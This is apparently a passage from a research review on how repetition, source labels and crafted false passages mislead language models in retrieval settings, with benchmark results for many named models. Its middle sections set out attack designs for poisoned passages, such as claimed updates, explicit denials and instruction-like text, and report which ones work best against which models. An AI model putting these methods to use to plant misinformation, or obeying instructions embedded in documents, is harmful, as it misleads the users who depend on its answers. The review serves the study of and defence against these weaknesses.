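Bouleimen and colleagues attribute an illusory truth effect to Gemma because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. They classify Qwen's result as a mere-exposure effect because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. Repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, but it lowered the model's ratings of how interesting the statements were.

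These labels overstate the distinction between Gemma and Qwen. For a statement in the middle of the scale, Gemma's fitted increase was about 0.9 points for truth and 0.8 to 0.9 points for importance. The larger difference between its averages therefore seems to come from where the statements started on each scale. The distinction also matters little for false claims, since repetition raised both models' truth ratings by about a point.

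The other posts in the feed also affected the ratings. Differences between sets of posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as differences between the statements themselves. Repetition, the choice of model and the type of rating together accounted for only 6%. The experiment was large enough to show the average effects of repetition clearly, but those averages would poorly predict how a model will rate any one statement.

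Earlier work also found large differences between models. In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) repeatedly gave models false information. According to Bouleimen and colleagues, this quickly lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o resisted it well. The GPT-5-nano result fits this, but the GPT-3 result shows that OpenAI's models have not always been resistant.

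### One source shown twice

Rating a single statement is a different task from choosing between documents that disagree. Earlier experiments on that choice, including those by Xie and colleagues and those in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), found that models tend to favor the claim that most passages support. But that claim also takes up more of the text, so a model may be responding to the repeated words rather than to the number of sources.

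Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They tested 13 openly available models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of descriptions of fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the researchers checked that both versions were plausible. Because everything was fictional, the models had no parametric knowledge of it. The descriptions were plain tables, so writing style couldn't affect the choice either.

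The researchers also invented the sources. They used government agencies, newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. Each model had to choose between answer A and answer B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They calculated its source preference as

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

where *C* is the prompt with no sources named and *C′* is the same prompt with a source attached to each table. They presented every pair in both orders, so a model that simply favoured the first table would not appear to favour a source.

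For example, suppose a model gives table A's answer a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If attributing table A to a social media user and table B to a government agency lowers that probability to 40%, the source preference is −10 points. If showing the user's table twice then raises the probability to 70%, the preference becomes +20 points, so repetition has shifted it by 30 points.

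When each claim appeared once, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and eleven did so when they could also decline to answer. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A private person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

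Schuster and colleagues then tested the strongest kind of source, a government agency, against the weakest, social media users. The agency supported one answer, and the users supported the other in three different arrangements. The table gives the average shift in preference compared with showing one user's table once.

| | Table shown once | Table shown twice |
|---|---|---|
| One user named | 0 (starting point) | 30.0 points |
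| Two users named | 6.2 points | 33.9 points |

Showing the same table again shifted the preference by about 30 points, even though it came from the same user. Naming a second user added only 4 to 6 points. If the models had mainly counted sources, adding the second user would have produced the larger shift. Most of what looks like majority following in this experiment is therefore a response to repeated text.

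The models' weak response to a second user may be reasonable. When two strangers on social media post identical tables, one may well have copied the other, so a careful reader might give the second table little weight. The models may also have overlooked a second name in a table's heading. Neither possibility explains why a second copy from the same user had such a large effect.

Repetition led all 13 models to favour the social media claim over the government's, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose truth ratings hardly changed in the social media simulation. A model can therefore show almost no illusory truth effect when it rates statements one at a time, and still favour a repeated claim when it has to choose between two. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither claim had a source.

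Asking the models to assess the sources, and telling them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice", weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Additional training, tried on only one small model, reduced the effect much further.

These numbers come from tests in which the models knew nothing about the subject, both answers were equally plausible, and the models had to choose immediately without reasoning in writing. Repetition would probably have less effect if a model already knew the answer or if one passage contained better evidence.

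### Paraphrases against separate documents

Exact copies are also easy to remove, so an attacker is more likely to reword a claim. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared rewordings of one document with separate documents from the web. Its dataset, GroupQA, contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Google searches supplied 15,058 documents arguing for either side, and the models read the most relevant paragraph of each.

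For 200 of the questions, Naphade recorded a model's answer without documents and then added documents that all supported the opposite answer. These were either paragraphs from different web pages or an OpenAI model's paraphrases of a single document. Naphade measured how often the answer flipped within ten documents and how many documents that took.

| Model | Flipped by separate documents | Flipped by paraphrases | Separate documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
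|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 "FL" (probably Flash-Lite) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers, but separate documents flipped answers sooner on average. The last two columns cover only the answers that flipped, so an answer that changes at the sixth paraphrase raises the average for paraphrases, while one that never changes is left out. With Llama-3.1-70B, separate documents flipped more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as their number grew.

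Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus. The differences are in the same direction for all four models, but they are modest. The gap is 6 or 7 points for Qwen and Llama, which is 13 or 14 of the 200 questions, and about 24 questions for Gemini.

The comparison may also have favoured the paraphrases. The average question had fewer than five documents on each side, but a model could read up to ten. If the separate documents ran out at around five and the paraphrases did not, the paraphrases had more chances to flip the answer.

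Another possible explanation is that the paraphrases were better written. Web paragraphs can be incomplete or barely relevant, and an automatic rating classed three quarters of those in GroupQA as weak evidence. One sample passage about the economics of diamond mining is just a bibliography entry. A language model rewording such text may make its point clearer. Naphade did not have the same model rewrite the separate documents too, which would have tested this.

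Two results count against this explanation. If tidier writing were the main cause, paraphrases should have had an advantage from the first document onwards, but with Llama-3.1-70B they started behind. More directly, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) found in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that replacing one document with one paraphrase of it lowered the accuracy of four models by 2 to 6 points. However, their original documents were synthetic text, with no web clutter for a paraphrase to remove. Better writing may therefore explain part of the GroupQA result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

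Repetition had less effect in tests where Naphade gave the models one document for each answer before adding more to one side. The models then needed more documents to change their answers, and changed them less often. With Llama-3.1-70B, additional paraphrases lost their effect faster than additional separate documents did. In some tests of the smaller models, paraphrases still had more effect than separate documents.

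Schuster and colleagues found a 30-point shift even though their models always saw two conflicting claims, but their tables contained only bare facts about fictional things. The models in GroupQA already favored some answers and had real arguments to compare, so repetition had less influence on their decisions.

The order of the documents made a smaller difference. When each answer had one supporting document, the models kept their original answer more often if its document came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the advantage was 3.5%. The health study by Amirshahi and colleagues found no advantage for the first position.

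Asking a model which document changed its answer would not reliably reveal these effects. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would most change its decision, then removed each document in turn to check. The model identified the correct document for only 26% of the questions.

GroupQA measures how easily an answer changes, not how often it becomes false. Many of its questions are debatable, and even a sensible reader might change sides after reading several opposing documents. The comparison between paraphrases and separate documents is still informative, because paraphrases of one argument give less reason to change sides than several different arguments do.

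### Repetition when no passage disagrees

Extra copies of a document do little to help a model find an answer. Ross and colleagues asked models 1,900 questions about fictional events, so the models could answer only from the documents. They supplied one document containing the answer, then up to five copies of it, five paraphrases, or five documents of different kinds, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia article. No document contradicted another.

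| Documents supplied | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies of it | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five different documents | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Five copies of a document gave no higher accuracy than one, and paraphrases helped only the smallest model. Five different documents raised accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points. Some of the added documents may have stated the answer more plainly, which could explain part of the gain. To check this, the researchers repeated the test for Llama-3.1-8B on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's wording. Accuracy still rose from 42% with one document to 65% with five different ones.

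Three of these models were also among the 13 that favoured repeated claims in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, so the difference in results comes from the task. A model that misses the answer in one document will probably miss it in an exact copy, but may find it in a different document. When a model has understood two conflicting claims and must pick one, a second copy of one claim can lead it to pick that claim, even though the copy adds no new information.

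This suggests that copies help an attacker most when the context also contains the correct answer. If only the attacker's text is relevant, several differently written passages should work better than several copies, because the model is more likely to pick up the planted answer from at least one of them. Ross and colleagues tested only how well models found the correct answer, so this is an inference.

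### Does the number of outlets matter?

Ross and colleagues told their models to answer from the documents, so the models had no reason to question those documents. Metales and colleagues instead asked models to judge whether a claim was true. The study used 80 false claims about invented people and presented each in one or more short reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

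The experiment tested two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Microsoft's phi4, and two larger ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted as true.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
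| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

Repetition in the strict sense (second row) made a clear difference only to phi4, whose acceptance rate tripled. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when they came from three outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost everything after a single report, so repetition could barely raise its rate.

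Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, but their result was nearly the reverse. In their experiment, repeating the text had much more effect than adding a second source. Their models had to choose between two claims, while here the model could reject the only claim it was given. The reports here also presented each outlet's copy as a separate publication, whereas Schuster and colleagues put two names on one table. The effect of repetition evidently depends on the task and the layout as well as on the model.

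Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, responded more to new wording than to copies. It accepted 64% of the claims with one report and 76% with three copies, a difference that could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Using wording to detect copies is sensible as long as nobody disguises them, but language models can reword an article in seconds, so different wording is weak evidence of independent reporting.

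Limiting the answers to "true" and "false" also seems to have hidden much of the repetition effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies from different outlets, and 100% after three differently worded reports. The rate for phi4 rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies. Both models answered "unsure" for most claims after one report, but accepted many of them after further reports that added no new evidence.

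Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such decline. Some of phi4's decline came from answers that ran past the length limit, but its acceptance rate was still only 61% without those answers. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's decline either, because the model accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

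The models were considerably less likely to accept false claims about subjects they knew. For false claims about well-known facts, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted 6 or 7% with no report, 16 to 31% with three copies of one report, and 25 to 51% with three differently worded reports. These figures compare three reports with none, so they don't show how much of the increase came from repetition and how much from the first report. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate with three copies, at 16%, but it is a 2025 model, so its results may not apply to more recent ones.

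Metales and colleagues also tested whether the models could use information about where the reports came from, by adding a note that the three copies were reprints of one wire story. The note had no significant effect on Llama or phi4, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate from 100% to 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 0%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro discounted the reports too heavily when given the note. Three reprints of a story are worth about as much as one report, so its acceptance rate should have been close to the 64% it showed after a single report. Instead, it rejected even the true claims about invented people. When the reports differed in wording, the note still lowered its acceptance rate from 100% to 36%. A false note calling the three copies independent did not significantly raise the rate. The model therefore seems to have treated the note as a general warning rather than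 as information about the number of sources.

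## What makes a single false passage persuasive?

Language models often accept a false claim that appears only once. In the news experiment by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every invented claim after a single report, while Llama 3.2 3B accepted very few. The effect of a false passage depends largely on the model, but also on how the passage presents its claim, and a presentation that misleads one model may not mislead another.

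### Relevance and signs of credibility

People judge web pages partly by signs of credibility, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested whether language models do the same. The researchers had GPT-4 write disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for web pages arguing for each answer. They cut each page down to the passage most relevant to the question, about 365 words long on average. The tests of Llama 2 used 2,208 passages on 238 questions.

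Each model read one passage for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and had to pick an answer using only the supplied text. The researchers then computed a win rate for each passage that had faced at least five different opponents:

win rate = pairings in which the model gave the passage's answer / all pairings of that passage

Four of the five models, all except GPT-4, were more likely to give the answer a passage supported when the passage was more similar to the question. The passage's readability and the variety of its vocabulary made no difference in any model.

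A relevant passage might also be well argued, so the researchers had another language model edit the "yes" passages and measured the win rates again. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the passages. Adding references, adding information or making the tone more objective gave no advantage over this baseline and sometimes lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the passage more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when they changed only one sentence.

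Ignoring references is sometimes reasonable, because anyone can add them to a page and the models could not look them up. The edits may also have been clumsy, since changing the tone of a whole passage can blur its argument. But the models' preference for relevance helps an attacker, who can write a passage for one particular question. That preference may partly explain why misleading documents outweighed helpful web pages in the health study by Amirshahi and colleagues.

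### Five ways to present a false answer

Attackers can do more than stay on topic. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five kinds of poisoned passage, each based on a different attack.

- Bare assertion: the passage presents the false answer as a fact.
- Invented authority: made-up experts or institutions support the false answer.
- Claimed update: the passage concedes that older sources gave the true answer, but claims that newer ones give the false answer.
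- Explicit denial: the passage names the true answer and gives a reason to reject it.
- Instruction-like text: the wording tells the model what to answer, rather than giving it information.

The researchers devised the explicit denial themselves. Earlier attacks had mostly left out the true answer or mentioned it only indirectly, presumably because naming it might trigger what the model had learned in training.

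The researchers planted one passage per question, using 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Bare assertion | Invented authority | Claimed update | Explicit denial | Instruction-like text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 72% | 86% | 87% |
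| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 77% | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% | 37% |

The most effective kind of passage varied by model. Explicit denial was the most effective against Mistral, instruction-like text against GPT-5.2, and claimed updates against GPT-5.5. On GPT-5.5, claimed updates succeeded on 69 to 91% of the questions, depending on the collection, compared with 30 to 46% for bare assertions.

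A test with only one kind of passage can therefore misrepresent how easily a model is misled. Of the eight models, GPT-5.5 was misled second least often by bare assertions but third most often by claimed updates. Newer models were not always harder to mislead. False passages misled GPT-5.2 more often than GPT-4o in all 15 combinations of passage type and question collection, by between 5 and 55 percentage points.

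Instruction-like text differs from the other four because it can work without convincing the model of anything. A model that follows a command in a document treats data as instructions, which is a separate weakness from relying on false information. The two weaknesses do not always occur together. Mistral had the highest rate of any model for explicit denial but one of the lowest for instruction-like text.

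False passages that cited invented experts were considerably more persuasive than bare assertions on six of the eight models. There was almost no difference on the other two, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, which were the most recent. The passages also differed from the bare assertions in other ways, so the invented experts may not account for the whole difference. Wan and colleagues found no benefit from adding references, but the two results are hard to compare because the references were added to an existing argument, whereas the invented experts endorsed one specific answer.

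Zhurekbay and colleagues isolated the effect of the denial by changing one part of their passages at a time and testing the results on four models. The full passages succeeded on 75.3% of the questions, averaged over the models and question collections. Removing the denial lowered this by about 17 points, to 58.3%. The drop was 18 to 19 points on Mistral, Llama and GPT-5-mini, and 12 on DeepSeek.

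Without their denials, the passages did only about 6 points better than bare assertions on the same models, so most of their advantage came from the denial. Passages with the denial cut to a single sentence still succeeded 70.7% of the time. When passages kept the language of correction but did not name the true answer, the success rate was 66.5%, so naming the true answer made the attack stronger. The researchers suggest that an unnamed "misconception" does not clearly refer to the answer in the model's memory. Placing the denial at the end of the passage removed most of its benefit, perhaps because the model treated the two answers as competing before it read a reason to reject one.

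Adding genuine passages did little to reduce the denial's success. With one poisoned passage and up to 19 genuine ones in the context, the success rate on Natural Questions stayed between 83 and 93% for Mistral and Llama. In earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding correct passages sharply reduced the success of bare assertions. A denial may remain more effective because it leads the model to discount any passage with the true answer. But the genuine passages in the denial tests were the next-best search results, and some may not have contained the answer.

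Small differences in these results mean little. Each combination of model, passage type and collection covers only 100 questions, and two tests of the same setup for Mistral differed by 4 to 6 points. The success rates also count any questions for which the passage was not retrieved, and these may have been more common for some kinds of passage than for others.

### Why a claimed update is hard to refute from memory

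A model can sometimes reject a bare assertion by comparing it with what it learned in training, but this works less well when the assertion is presented as an update. Suppose a passage says that season 4 of *Chicago Fire* was long listed with 23 episodes but that corrected records now give 24. This doesn't contradict what a model that learned 23 in training has learned, because the model would be expected to have learned the old figure if the correction were genuine.

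Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose that a model compares the answers 24 and 23, and then takes into account that it remembers 23:

odds of 24 after = odds of 24 before × P(remembers 23 | 24 is right) / P(remembers 23 | 23 is right)

Consider a model that learned the answer 23 in training and then retrieves a passage that gives 24. In this example, which uses made-up probabilities, the model had a 90% chance of learning 23 if 23 is right. If the passage simply asserts 24 and is correct, then 24 was always the right answer. Most of the training text would have given 24, and the model would have had perhaps a 10% chance of learning 23. Having learned 23 therefore divides the odds that 24 is right by nine. If the passage instead says the answer has changed from 23 to 24, the training text would have given 23 even if the update were true. The chance of learning 23 is then 90% whether or not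 the update is true, so having learned it doesn't change the odds.

Zhurekbay and colleagues explain the GPT-5.5 result in a similar way. Denials present the true answer as having always been wrong, which a model with reliable knowledge can check, while updates present it as out of date. They did not test this explanation directly, but their scoring method is unlikely to account for the result. The method counts a reply as a success even if it mentions the planted answer only to reject it, which could favour passages that lead a model to discuss both answers. But denials also mention both answers, and they succeeded half as often as updates on GPT-5.5.

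The model could still check whether the fact is likely to have changed. The holder of a political office changes regularly, but the number of episodes in a season that ended in 2016 can change only if a recount or records check finds an error. Such corrections are rare, so a careful reader would want good evidence for one. The high success rates of claimed updates against GPT-5.5 suggest that it did not consistently apply this test. One defence in the same study stopped nearly all claimed updates on GPT-5.2 by making the model weigh the passages against its own knowledge, but a model that always preferred its own knowledge would also reject genuine updates.

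### First drafts and revised evidence

Careful rewriting can make false evidence much more effective. In *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 distorted real news articles into 4,800 false claims on eight subjects, including health, technology and sports. It then wrote supporting evidence for each claim. Other instances of the model checked the evidence for conflicts with well-known facts and revised it to remove them.

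The researchers asked models to rate how strongly they believed each claim, from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The table shows the average ratings for the hardest third of the claims, which stayed close to the original articles but subtly changed their conclusions.

| Model | Claim alone | First-draft evidence | Revised once | Revised three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
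| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

The first draft of the evidence for a false claim had almost no effect on average, and it made GPT-5 more sceptical of the claim. Revising that evidence once moved every model from disbelief to the upper half of the scale, and further rounds of revision added less.

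The size of the change also depended on the claim. For the easiest third, which openly contradicted known facts, the average rating rose from 1.3 to 2.9 after three rounds, still just below the middle of the scale. For the hardest claims, it rose by about 1.6 points. The paper reports a 93% average increase in belief scores, but this figure is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0.

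A single piece of evidence, revised three times, raised GPT-5's ratings by 85%, compared with about 120% for the full set. Human experts rated the revised evidence 3.8 out of 5 for credibility on average and judged 89.5% of the samples credible.

Ratings like these may not predict which answer a model will give. In the 2024 study of disputed questions, Wan, Wallace and Klein asked models to rate passages individually and found little relation between the ratings and the passages' win rates. Wan, Wu and colleagues therefore also tested the models' practical advice with 800 questions, such as whether the user needs a vaccination. The false evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's. Many of GPT-5's changes replaced a cautious recommendation with potentially harmful advice.

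The researchers also wrote evidence for false claims from 16 existing datasets of real-world misinformation. First drafts were more effective for these claims than for those GPT-4.1 had invented for the experiment, raising belief scores by 11 to 31% in the four models tested. One round of revision brought the total increase to between 56 and 104%. Revision made the evidence more persuasive for both kinds of claim, but first drafts may be ineffective only for invented ones.

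### Medical claims, their format and their apparent source

Medical text often has a recognisable format, such as a hospital note, and a clear source, such as a patient or a clinical guideline. In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to spot false medical information in three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes to which physicians had added one invented recommendation, 140 examples of misinformation from online forums, and simulated cases that physicians had checked.

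The models accepted almost half of the false recommendations in discharge notes, but far fewer of the false claims from forums. The formal style of the notes may have made the false advice more believable, but the claims also differed. Common health rumours have probably appeared in the models' training text along with rebuttals, while nobody had rebutted the recommendations invented for the study. Testing the effect of format alone would require putting the same claim in both kinds of text.

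Omar and colleagues presented each claim neutrally and then with ten kinds of faulty argument. Most of these arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim or made little difference. An appeal to popularity had the largest effect, lowering acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. Acceptance rose overall only with appeals to authority and with slippery-slope arguments, which warn that one step will lead to a chain of bad consequences.

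Saying that many people believe a claim is different from showing the claim several times, so the result for popularity doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that repeated text can lead a model to adopt a claim. The models in this study also had to report whether the text contained faulty reasoning, so an obvious appeal to popularity may have served as a warning.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, measured whether a false claim changes a model's answer to a medical question, rather than whether the model notices the claim. They added one misleading sentence to each of 10,932 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 model configurations. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the originally correct answers, 51.5% became wrong, mostly because the model chose the option the sentence supported.

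The apparent source of the sentence made a large difference. The sentence overturned 65.2% of correct answers when it had no stated source, 69.5% when it seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note, and only 18.5% when it was presented as the patient's own belief. The small gain from naming an authority is compatible with the small effect of references in the 2024 study, because the models seem to accept plain statements by default, which leaves little room for an authority to increase acceptance. The results also resemble the ranking of institutions above individuals that Schuster and colleagues found.

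The kind of falsehood also mattered. Invented exceptions to medical rules, such as a made-up reason why a patient can't take a drug, overturned 64.1% of correct answers. False thresholds overturned 60.9%, but irrelevant details presented as important overturned only 20.9%. The model can ignore an irrelevant detail, but a false rule leads directly to a different answer.

Some of the changed answers may not have been mistakes. Clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer remained correct in 84.3% of cases. In the other cases, the added sentence may have made a different answer reasonable.

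The models did much better when Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a true statement supporting the correct option and a false one supporting each of the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, nearly the same as with no added statements. However, 18.7% of the originally correct answers still became wrong, so some initially wrong answers must have become right.

Models were even more likely to choose a wrong option when a sentence asserted it without any medical reason than when the sentence gave the benchmark's invented evidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the two kinds of sentence on 8,627 of the benchmark's questions. For each question, both sentences supported the same wrong option and had the same kind of source. The table shows how often each model chose that option.

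| Model | Invented evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

GPT-5.4 resisted the invented evidence best, but the assertion misled it more than twice as often as the evidence did, possibly because a knowledgeable model can check medical evidence, while an assertion contains no facts to check. A sentence that identifies the answer may also look like an answer key, especially in a multiple-choice test. In either case, the source matters more when the sentence gives no other reason to believe it. The assertion increased GPT-5.4's chance of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority, 53 when it had no stated source, and only 4 when it came from a patient.

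This result may not conflict with the experiments in which bare assertions were among the weakest attacks and good evidence greatly strengthened a claim, because the studies made different comparisons. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared passages that all stated the false answer, some with additional reasons to believe it, and Wan, Wu and colleagues also kept the claim and added evidence for it. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared an assertion with evidence that replaced it. Together, the results suggest that stating the answer directly is very effective, and that convincing reasons can make it more so. The invented evidence in the medical test was also only one sentence long, and nobody had revised it in response to criticism, so more elaborate evidence might have done better.

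The two kinds of sentence also seem to affect a model's reasoning at different points. Linzmayer and Elhadad examined 40 cases in which the smallest model chose the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence in its written reasoning. They cut off each piece of reasoning at various points, placed the first part after a copy of the question without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. If the model still chose the wrong option, the misleading sentence must have influenced it through the reasoning already written.

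The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning when the passage gave invented evidence, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it made only a bare assertion. The evidence therefore seems to have shaped the medical argument from early on, while the assertion mainly affected the conclusion. However, there was no reasoning from uninfluenced answers for comparison, and a model may normally settle on its answer late.

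Readers would often see no sign of this influence. In a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.4's visible replies left out the assertion 87% of the time and the invented evidence 52% of the time. When the reply left out the assertion, the model had chosen the wrong option 61% of the time. When it left out the invented evidence, the model had chosen the wrong option only 2% of the time, so the evidence had usually not swayed it.

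### False claims from the user

A false claim can also come from the user's question, sometimes as an unstated assumption, which linguists call a false presupposition. For example, someone who asks how far to live from 5G towers to avoid radiation assumes that the towers emit harmful radiation, and any answer that gives a distance implies the same. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines this problem in political questions.

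Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) used this question in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, a larger study of implicit misinformation. They collected 216 false claims from real conversations with chatbots and from social media. For each claim, they had GPT-4 write five types of question based on patterns in real messages. One type asked directly whether the claim was true. The other four stated it as background, took it for granted, included it in a personal story, or surrounded it with supporting arguments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the replies from 1, for accepting the claim, to 5, for correcting it fully. Its scores closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of 70 questions.

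All 15 models in the study handled implicit claims substantially worse than explicit ones. Knowing more about a claim did not necessarily help a model correct it, which suggests that models often did not check the implicit claim. The models were also more likely to reinforce false claims that appeared after their training data ended. As with claimed updates, they had no stored knowledge to contradict these claims.

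Models gave little trust to patients in the medical tests but accept users' assumptions, probably because the claims are presented differently. A sentence about what a patient believes identifies the claim as an opinion, and the model can answer the medical question without accepting it. In the 5G question, the false claim is part of the request, so the model has to correct the user before it can give a sensible answer.

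Users can also argue for a false claim over several messages. *The Earth is Flat because...* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite it to support the claim that models adopt misinformation when the user's arguments resemble evidence. They suggest that evidence may matter more than bare assertion in a long conversation, although they found the opposite for a single question. A user who can reply to the model's objections is much like the revisers in *The Facade of Truth*, who improved their evidence after each round of criticism.

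A document can outweigh the user's wording when the two conflict. In the health study by Amirshahi and colleagues, even a user who already doubted the false claim would almost always have received a wrong answer when the model was given the most damaging documents.

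## When does a model decline to answer instead of repeating the false claim?

A model may decline to answer because the retrieved text contains no answer, or because the answer it contains looks false. Most instructions to abstain cover only the first case, so they usually don't apply to a false passage, which does contain an answer.

### Enough to answer, and true

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the first judgement. A question has sufficient context if some plausible answer to it follows from the retrieved text. The definition does not require the answer to be true, because the researchers wanted a label that a system could work out while answering, without being given the correct answer. Contradictory text counts as insufficient unless it also shows which answer applies.

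The table applies the definition to the question about season 4 of *Chicago Fire*, which has 23 episodes.

| Retrieved text | Sufficient? | Is the stated number true? |
|---|---|---|
| One page gives 23 | Yes | Yes |
| Pages about the cast, with no episode count | No | No number stated |
| One page gives 24 | Yes | No |
| One page gives 23 and another gives 24 | No | One of the two is |

Adding a single false page to irrelevant ones therefore makes the context sufficient, while adding it to a context that already has a true page makes that context insufficient.

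Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether a context was sufficient to answer a question. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then used it to sort questions from three collections and found that models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. The models also answered 35 to 62% of these questions correctly. Some correct answers came from what the models had learned in training, some were good guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some combined that learned information with a partial clue in the context. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

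Supplying documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is intended, since the documents supplied many of the missing answers. But the models also gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, even when the documents contained enough information to answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that supplying any text may raise a model's confidence, though they did not test this.

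They also built a filter that combines the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer is right, and withholds the answer if the combined score is too low. Among the answers released, the share of correct ones rose by up to 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. A convincing false passage could still get past the filter, because the context would count as sufficient and the model might be confident after reading it.

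### The same questions with missing and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the two judgements separately with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It uses 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions are built on two Wikipedia passages each. Every model saw each question with five passages, in up to four versions:

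- Supportive: all five places hold passages that the dataset marks as evidence for the answer, with repeats where there are too few.
- Degraded: three places hold such passages, and two hold near misses, which a search program ranked highly but which lack the answer.
- Missing: all five passages are near misses.
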